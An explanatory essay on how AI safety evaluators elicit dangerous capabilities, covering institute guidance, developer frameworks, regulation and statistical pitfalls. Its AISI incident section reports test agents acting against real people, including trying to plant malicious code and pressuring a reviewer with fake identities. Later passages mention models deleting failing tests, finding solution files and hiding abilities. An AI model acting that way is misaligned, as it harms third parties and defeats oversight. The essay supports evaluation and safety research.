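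Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. They expect that a future trial might find a larger benefit, which seems reasonable. But the quality of a model's advice is still a score for one component, and only another trial with people could show how many more of them would finish the task. A trial with novices would also reveal little about trained biologists, who are better at spotting bad advice and carrying out good advice.

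## What developers, institutes and rules ask of elicitation

A model can score very differently on a test that imitates a novice than on one that imitates a trained biologist or a state. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose abilities to match and how much effort to put into it. Government institutes, AI developers and lawmakers have published guidance or rules relevant to these decisions, most of them voluntary.

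### How the UK institute elicits capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute describes five kinds of elicitation. Its researchers write prompts that encourage a model to plan or break a task into parts, and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They may generate several answers and choose the best. They also put models in agent scaffolds, and sometimes set up several copies of a model to criticise one another's work.

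None of these methods changes the model itself. The list leaves out fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, although the Frontier Model Forum allows extra training in its maximal capability evaluations. The institute offers its list only as examples, so it may well fine-tune models too. Fine-tuning probably matters most when the expected attacker has a copy of the model, because the developer published it or someone stole it.

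AISI's Science of Evaluations team wrote a checklist to make elicitation experiments comparable across the institute. Researchers who follow it set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures and work through the prompting methods that could improve the model's performance. They also report experiments that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Such a record would also help people interpret a low score, because failure after fifty attempts to improve the set-up is much better evidence of a model's limits than failure after two.

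The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. METR found hints of the same problem when it compared scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to work better in a simple loop, while GPT-5 seemed to work better in a more elaborate scaffold.

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), attackers vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their access to computing power. Knowledge of the field helps them write good prompts and judge the answers. These advantages don't always go together. More computing power would have done little for the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, who often couldn't tell good advice from bad. An experienced hacker with a small budget may have the knowledge but too little computing power. A statement that a test matched "a realistic attacker"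 therefore needs to specify that attacker's knowledge and computing budget. Computing power is the easiest of these to quantify, as AISI did in its June 2026 study of token budgets.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose evaluators try each of 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of success on each task. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 69% on average, by luck. On new tasks, it would average about 50%.

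The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, describes tuning and testing on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets to prevent this. Evaluators should explore with two to five tasks, use 70 to 80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the other 20 to 30% for the final score.

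The split makes low scores harder to interpret. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and evaluators keep 25 for the final test, a model with an 11% success rate would fail all 25 about one time in twenty. By the same statistical standard, failing all 100 tasks would rule out success rates above about 3%. The difference matters if a developer wants to use the result to justify going without a safeguard. NAAIMES notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that evaluators with a very large set of tasks don't need to use as many for tuning.

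The split also suits some threats better than others. The held-out score fits an attacker who wants one method that works against many targets, because that attacker needs a prompt that works on new tasks. An attacker with a single target, who can see whether an attempt worked, can use 20 prompts as 20 tries and needs only one to succeed. Evaluators can still measure this second threat on held-out tasks by allowing several tries at each. As NAAIMES points out, counting a task as solved if any try succeeds measures something different from averaging the tries, so evaluators should choose the method that fits the test's purpose and report which one they used.

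NAAIMES wants evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but sometimes to use different prompts and settings for different models. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works badly for one model reveals little about its abilities. ARC Prize drew a similar distinction when it began publishing scores from both its standard set-up and developers' adapters.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the settings behind a score, including the reasoning effort, the number of tries, whether the developer's safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them. Evaluators should name the company that ran the model, because some providers may allow a shorter context or use a compressed version of the model. They should also keep full logs of what the model received and produced, which others could search for near misses that a pass-or-fail score hides.

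The guidance covers tests that software or another model can grade automatically. It excludes trials with human users. For agents, it refers evaluators to other documents on scaffolds and test environments, although NAAIMES thinks many of the recommendations apply to agents too. The advice is therefore most complete for a model answering questions, which is close to what a component score measures. The guidance also recommends measuring the parts of a capability separately, or at least making sure that one part doesn't distort the measurement of another.

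### What developers promise

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%.

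These percentages cover much more than elicitation, including who makes decisions and how much risk a company accepts. They also measure only what developers wrote down, so a company that tests thoroughly but describes its methods in one sentence would score badly. Still, many commitments were so vague that a company's later decisions would be hard to predict. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pausing development, and a promise to elicit capabilities "as appropriate" would be hard to break.

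The SaferAI researchers also argue that developers may need to update their safeguards even when a model has not changed, because outsiders may have built a better scaffold for it. Test results can go out of date for the same reason. Retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games with no retraining, so a score measured without them could become misleading as soon as users turned them on.

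OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests that approximate what the expected attacker could extract from a model. It applies to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can measure such harm in a test, so evaluators measure abilities that might lead to it and compare them with two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

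OpenAI also has to decide how often to test. It says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the resulting plan, which combines "scalable evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent but more rigorous "deep dives". Scalable evaluations can track many versions of a model, but if they use a weaker set-up than the deep dives, they may miss a new ability that a deep dive would detect. Occasionally running both on the same version would show how much their results differ.

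OpenAI has since published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also has sections on input from external experts and on "systemic risk", EU law's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the protective measures, called AI Safety Levels, that each would require. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has sections on Risk Reports and their external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them.

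External review could improve elicitation because a reviewer with access to the model can test whether a better scaffold would raise a published score. Someone who only reads the score cannot check this. How much reviewers can learn depends on their access, time and computing budget.

Some of these promises now have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. What counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator can check whether a company has met a commitment to a specific level of elicitation, so the law could encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

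### OpenAI's thresholds in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI released Sol, its most capable model, together with the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the release, states that the company was treating all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Under-elicitation weakens the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability more than the conclusion that it has one. If a model shows the ability in a poor set-up, the finding would still hold in a better one, although evaluators would need to check that hints or other help hadn't produced the success. But the conclusion that "none reached the threshold" is only as strong as the evaluators' attempt to draw out the ability. The High rating in cybersecurity also leaves open how confident OpenAI was that the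 models fell short of Critical, where a low score could again result from the set-up.

A month later, OpenAI used more cautious wording about a stronger model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and several days of internal tests.

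Under a "cannot rule out" standard, weak tests give a developer more reason to add safeguards, because they leave more doubt about whether a model has a dangerous ability. A developer that adds safeguards only after a model demonstrates the ability has less work to do if its tests are weak. But on a strict reading of Barnett and Thiergart's argument about upper bounds, a developer could never rule anything out, so someone has to judge when the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore. OpenAI's use of expert assessments alongside test results fits that, though it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check than a numerical threshold would.

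### Rules in Europe and the United States

Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to NAAIMES's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter also requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

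Roughly, a test has internal validity if its result has the cause the evaluators claim. The brain-decoding method that relied on word durations would have failed this. Reproducibility means that other people can repeat the test and get the same result. Madishetty could not do so with the released code for reading facial muscles. External validity means that the result carries over to conditions outside the test.

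An under-elicited score can easily be internally valid and reproducible. If evaluators test a model without tools and with a small token budget, they may get the same low score every time, and that score may accurately measure the model under those conditions. The problem is external validity, because an attacker would use tools and more tokens. To defend the score, the developer would have to show that the test conditions resembled the attacker's or that the difference hardly mattered.

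The United States has a published draft on testing methods and a separate, secret testing programme. NIST, the federal standards agency, announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the voluntary guidance for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. In July, NAAIMES was still basing much of its own advice on the draft, including its advice on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation".

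According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. A confidence interval usefully shows how much a score might vary if evaluators repeated the test in the same way. It can still give false comfort, because a thousand runs in a poor set-up would produce a very narrow interval around a score that is far too low.

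The secret programme is the Trump administration's voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities. It comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, and the White House finished the framework by the order's deadline, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process should work:

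1. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks and a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define.
3. The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

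The White House kept its AI framework unpublished and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later in August, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

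Testers have decent reasons to keep their tasks secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and its score would overstate its abilities. Detailed cyber tests might also help attackers. But neither reason obviously applies to general facts about the set-up, such as the token budget or whether an agent had tools.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work, assess the models independently while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but it could help with under-elicitation in particular. If a second team got a higher score from the same model by using a different scaffold, that would show the first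 score was too low.

### The cost of a realistic test

In late July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test acted against real targets, though their task was to solve a challenge in a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents the internet access a human attacker would have and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. The developers trusted AISI to do this, and evaluators commonly used such set-ups to measure a model's maximum capability.

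AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

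AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task, but agents sometimes behaved this way with correct instructions too. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

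Open internet access also made the test harder to interpret, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and nine out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start. The formula for repeated attempts would also be unreliable, because a later agent may succeed with an earlier one's help. NAAIMES recommends disabling internet access unless a test needs it, but for a different reason: models can look up benchmark answers.

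The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and a review of its test design. Evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. By 1 October, AISI had made the promised changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI (2026) argued in a follow-up on 23 October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

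The pause also delayed independent evidence about cyber capabilities when it would have been especially valuable. Only ten days after AISI stopped the runs, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

Tighter controls may also make the tests less like real attacks. An attacker's agent can download any tool it finds, while an agent in a restricted test can use only what the evaluators allow. AISI aims to preserve the realism that its cyber tests need. Scores may hardly change if the permitted tools cover everything useful for a task. If some useful tools are missing, a model tested in November could score lower than it would have in July, even though it is no less capable. AISI could estimate the effect by rerunning one of July's models on the same simulated network with the new controls.

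## Elicitation practice judged by the standards of decoding research

Rerunning one of July's models under AISI's new controls would be an ordinary experiment in decoding research. Jayalath and Parker Jones, for example, kept the same brain reader, changed one setting at a time and scored the whole system after each change. Good decoding studies report seven results that help readers work out where a score came from. Each has a counterpart in a dangerous-capability test:

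| Result in a decoding study | Counterpart in a dangerous-capability test | Error possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Component alone | The model without tools, answering once | Crediting the model with its tools' work |
| Prior alone | The tools and people without the model, or the model without the question | Treating guesses, or what users could do anyway, as the model's contribution |
| Combination | The model with the tools and help its expected user would have | Mistaking a weak part for a weak system |
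| Noise control | The same set-up with an agent that does nothing or acts at random | Counting successes that the scoring rule gives away |
| Settings tuned on separate data | Prompts and scaffolds developed on some tasks and scored on others | Mistaking lucky tuning for ability |
| Oracle score | The share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds | Missing good answers that a user could pick out |
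| Range of budgets | Scores at several token limits | Mistaking a limit on spending for a limit on ability |

### An example with school timetables

Suppose evaluators ask a system to write timetables for 100 schools. Each school describes its needs in ordinary English, and a timetable counts as right only if it meets all of them. A language model alone gets 20 right, and a scheduling program alone, on its standard settings, gets 15. When the model turns each description into instructions for the program, they get 60 right together.

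| Results reported | Conclusion a reader might draw | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model: 20% | The model is little use for timetables | With the program, it is right three times as often |
| Program: 15% | The program is little use for timetables | It does well with good instructions |
| Model and program separately | Together they would get 35% at most | They get 60% |
| Together: 60% | The model is good at timetables | The program might have got 58% alone |
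| Model, and both together | The model is essential and the program adds 40 points | The program might have got 58% alone |
| Program, and both together | The program is essential and the model adds 45 points | The model might have got 58% alone |

The 35% limit would be correct for a system that only chose between the model's timetable and the program's. So at least 25 of the 60 successes were for schools where the model and the program had each failed alone.

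The model's share of the 60% has no single correct figure. Adding the model to the program gains 45 points, and adding the program to the model gains 40. These gains sum to 85 because both include the timetables that required the model and the program together. If people already have the program, the 45-point gain is the better estimate of what releasing the model would change.

The comparison also requires equal budgets. If the model has a 20% chance of producing a correct timetable on each try at every school, four tries without the program would produce at least one correct timetable for 59% of schools. A combined system that used four times as many tries might therefore reach 60% because of the retries rather than the program.

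### The model, its tools and the test questions

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to safety reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the developers fully described how they had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what results would have overturned their conclusions. Current reports may be better, since these three predate the standard and several generations of models have followed, but they were among the most detailed of their time.

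All three reports include question-and-answer tests, which come closest to scoring the component alone, but even those scores depend on the format. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to choose one correct option. SecureBio, which created the test, later required them to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first result would have missed the improvement. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes a similar point by asking readers for the capital of Laos, first with no options and then with a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

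A prior-only baseline for a multiple-choice test is the model's score when it sees the options but not the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on keeping hazardous knowledge out of training data, reports this check for WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of biology questions relevant to weapons. Three models, shown only the options, all chose the right one for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. With four options, three models guessing independently would all be right about 1.6% of the time. If they shared a habit unrelated to the answers, such as always choosing the first option, they would all be right about 25% of the time.

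The options must therefore have revealed something about the correct answer. Some of these successes may reflect real knowledge, since a model might recognise the only true statement in a list. Still, an evaluator who skipped the check could credit a model with hazardous knowledge it lacks.

The other prior-only baseline is what people achieve with their usual tools but without the model. Human trials often include this baseline, as Active Site's did with its internet-only group. Automated benchmarks more often come with scores from human experts, which are useful but don't show what a novice with a search engine could do. Reed and colleagues found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report left out even expert scores. When they added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of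 one test.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results for the model combined with different tools or safeguards, or to state that they didn't test any. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% with a standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding, larger resource limits and the best of five attempts. This is close to what a decoding study would report, but the last step changes both the resource limits and the number of attempts, so a reader couldn't tell which change raised the score.

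### A score for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports a noise control for τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. An agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. An agent that scored 40% on the airline tasks would therefore have been only two points ahead of one that did nothing. The scoring software checks whether the agent leaves the customer database in the correct state, and when the agent should refuse a refund, the correct state is an unchanged database.

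The do-nothing control works because it removes all ability but leaves the loophole open. Without it, an evaluator may mistake a flaw in the scoring for a dangerous ability. The control misses loopholes that an agent must act to exploit. NAAIMES warns, for example, that models may find solution files left in a test environment or delete tests that their code fails. It recommends reading transcripts, with help from language models when there are too many for people to read. The STREAM checklist doesn't ask for a do-nothing run by name, though its request for alternative test conditions could cover one.

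To support a low score, evaluators need the opposite control, a case where they ought to find an ability. One team could train a model to show a skill only when given a password, and a second team could try to elicit the skill without it. If the second team fails, its low scores for other models deserve less trust. Success would be weaker evidence about those scores, because recovering a deliberately hidden skill may be easier than finding the best tools for an ordinary model.

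### Tuning, selection and budgets

NAAIMES recommends tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another, but readers often can't tell whether evaluators did so. STREAM's sample text for developers describes a team that first tries its methods on a representative subset of the questions, but it doesn't state whether the final score excludes those questions. If the score includes them, it may partly reflect luck. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded, which would help readers judge how much luck could have contributed.

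McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be most useful for selection. The maximum is the best single run's score, so it can be far below the oracle score, which counts a task as solved if any run solves it. Suppose a model makes ten runs through a set of tasks and solves a different tenth of them each time. Its average and maximum scores are both 10%, but its oracle score is 100%. A user who could recognise the successful attempts would do far better than either published score.

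STREAM's sample text also includes an oracle score without calling it one. The fictional evaluators in the sample generate five answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest. Developers should label such a result as an oracle score and also report the score from a selection method available to users.

To get full credit for describing elicitation under STREAM, a developer must state the resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens. This is useful, but a result at one limit doesn't show how performance changes with a larger budget. AISI publishes results at several budgets for its cyber tests. On its simulated networks, AISI found that performance rose with the logarithm of the budget and did not plateau in the range tested. A nearly flat curve, like the one on HealthBench, can support a low score because it suggests that a larger budget would help little with the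 scaffold used.

### How often researchers describe the set-up

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Of the 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) stated whether reasoning was on. Of those on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had used them. Overall, 1.18% disclosed all the settings that applied, although this share rose from 0.60% in 2023 papers to 3.00% in 2026 papers.

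These figures measure what papers disclose, so they don't show how often researchers tested models badly. A researcher who gave a model no tools may have seen no reason to say so. The audit covers academic papers on many subjects, and developers or government institutes may describe dangerous-capability tests more fully. Still, a low score is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know whether the model was allowed to reason.

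Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a paper needs only about two sentences to state the exact model version, the kind of capability it makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on.

### Why the 12% figure is weak evidence

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how much performance a series of poor choices could hide. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. They then apply nine downgrades and estimate the fraction of performance left after each. Multiplied together, these fractions come to about 12%, which would reduce the score to 9.9%.

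The multiplication assumes that the downgrades act independently. In the illustration, removing tools leaves 69% of performance and removing the scaffold leaves 53%, so multiplying gives 37% for removing both. But if the model can reach its tools only through the scaffold, removing the scaffold already removes the tools, and removing both would leave 53%. Multiplication can also understate a loss, for example when two features can replace each other and performance drops only if both are missing.

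Four of the factors in the illustration also involve a change of model. For example, the estimate for turning off reasoning compares Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for removing tools compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. These four factors alone reduce performance to 29%, but some of that loss comes from weaker models rather than the settings named in the labels.

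Three of the nine factors come from results on SWE-Bench Verified, but all three compare different models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from the nearest public comparisons. So none of the nine directly measures the effect of changing one setting on one model on this benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor present the figure only as an illustration. To measure the combined loss, researchers could run Claude Opus 4.6 with all the weak settings at once, as a decoding study would.

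### When evaluators' failure limits what users can do

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish the most a model could ever do, but they leave room for a narrower claim. To judge misuse, evaluators need to know only what people can get from the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops this argument, which has four main steps:

1. Evaluators assemble a red team, a group that stands in for the users they are worried about and tries to get the dangerous result.
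2. The red team works with the same model, in conditions at least as favourable as those users would have.
3. The team is at least as skilled as the users and works at least as hard.
4. If the team fails, the users would probably fail too.

In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. This argument covers only what people can draw out of a model. Redwood treats the possibility that a model deliberately hides an ability as a separate and harder problem.

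The red team has to be at least as likely to succeed as all the relevant users combined, so being better than each of them isn't enough. Suppose the team makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. It has a 37% chance of failing every time. If 10,000 users each make one independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed.

### Users with more time, better tools or later methods

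The argument is weak against users who can spend much more time than the evaluators. In STREAM's sample report, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, or 48 person-weeks. Ten equally skilled people could match that in five weeks, and they might also have a larger token budget. If a score rises by six percentage points whenever the budget doubles, eight times the evaluators' budget might add 18 points, so evaluators who measured 24% should allow for about 42%. This is an extrapolation, but it is more informative than treating 24% as the limit.

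Better tools may invalidate the argument entirely, especially if the user is a state with software or experts that the evaluators lack. Barnett and Thiergart mention advantages that evaluators can have, such as access to models without safety training and the ability to train a model for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or someone steals them. The developer could still claim that amateurs using its own service would probably fail, but it would need separate evidence about a state with a stolen copy.

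Later methods are harder to plan for because nobody can yet test them. Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the tests as new methods appear. OpenAI also monitors new elicitation methods and reassesses its tests as needed, according to its framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

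Suppose a model scores 10%, the developer would act at 25%, and new methods add about three percentage points a month. The 15-point gap is the safety margin, and it would be gone in about five months. If testing and installing safeguards together take two months, the next test has to start within about three.

Repeated tests help only while the developer can still respond. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers or withdraw it, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A safety margin for an open model therefore has to cover improvements over a much longer period.

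### Objections to fuller elicitation

The most obvious objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Ten settings with three options each give 59,049. Changing one setting at a time takes only 21 tests, but it can miss options that work only together. Evaluators can look for some of these by also testing random combinations. If 5% of all combinations would succeed every time, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Failure on all 60 would therefore be evidence that successful combinations are rare. Some could still exist, and attackers would look for promising ones instead of choosing at random.

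Full elicitation is also expensive because it uses many tokens and a lot of expert time. NAAIMES calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. One compromise is to use a cheap set-up on every task and a strong one on a random sample. Suppose a model scores 12% on 400 tasks with the cheap set-up. On a random sample of 40 of those tasks, the strong set-up solves ten that the cheap one failed and fails two that the cheap one solved. The net gain of eight tasks, or 20 percentage points, suggests that the strong set-up would score about 32% on the full set.

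With only 40 tasks, the gain could plausibly be about 16 points larger or smaller. A developer that would act at 60% could reasonably conclude that this set-up is below its threshold, because even the upper estimate is about 48%. A developer that would act at 40% would need to test the system on more tasks or add safeguards. Neither developer could rule out that a set-up it had not tried would do much better.

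Another objection is that strong elicitation overstates ordinary risk, and it often does if people read an expert's result as a forecast of what most users will achieve. NAAIMES notes that elicitation doesn't always have to aim for a model's upper limit and should match what the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators can report one score for a novice and another for an expert with a large budget, and say which users each represents. Failure in the expert set-up is good evidence that less capable users would fail too, but success shows only that such an expert could succeed, so ordinary users need a separate test.

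Strong elicitation today may also help predict what less skilled users will be able to do later. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast future capabilities. That gives developers a reason to care about expert results even when ordinary users can't yet match them.

Developers should check whether safety margins overlap before adding a separate one for every source of uncertainty. Three margins that each multiply the estimated risk by 1.5 would together multiply it by about 3.4. If all three allow for the same scaffold improvement, the combined margin counts that improvement three times, much as the 12% illustration may count some losses more than once.

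Finally, publishing elicitation details may help attackers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A prompt that gets past safeguards is one example. Most of the seven results don't require publishing anything so specific. A developer can report scores, token limits, the number of attempts and whether the model had tools without releasing the prompts or the scaffold's code. Attackers could still learn from a score alone that a better method exists, so some results may need to stay private.

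McCaslin and colleagues propose leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The public report would include a statement from the third party. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that technical measures and safeguards used in other industries can probably manage the main problems with giving outside evaluators more access.

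The public would then have to rely on the outside evaluators' competence and independence. The evaluators could still make a specific claim, for example that they had reviewed the private set-up, rerun some of the tests and found no cheap change that raised the score above a stated level. Readers could judge that claim better if the evaluators also gave the budget and how long they had spent looking.
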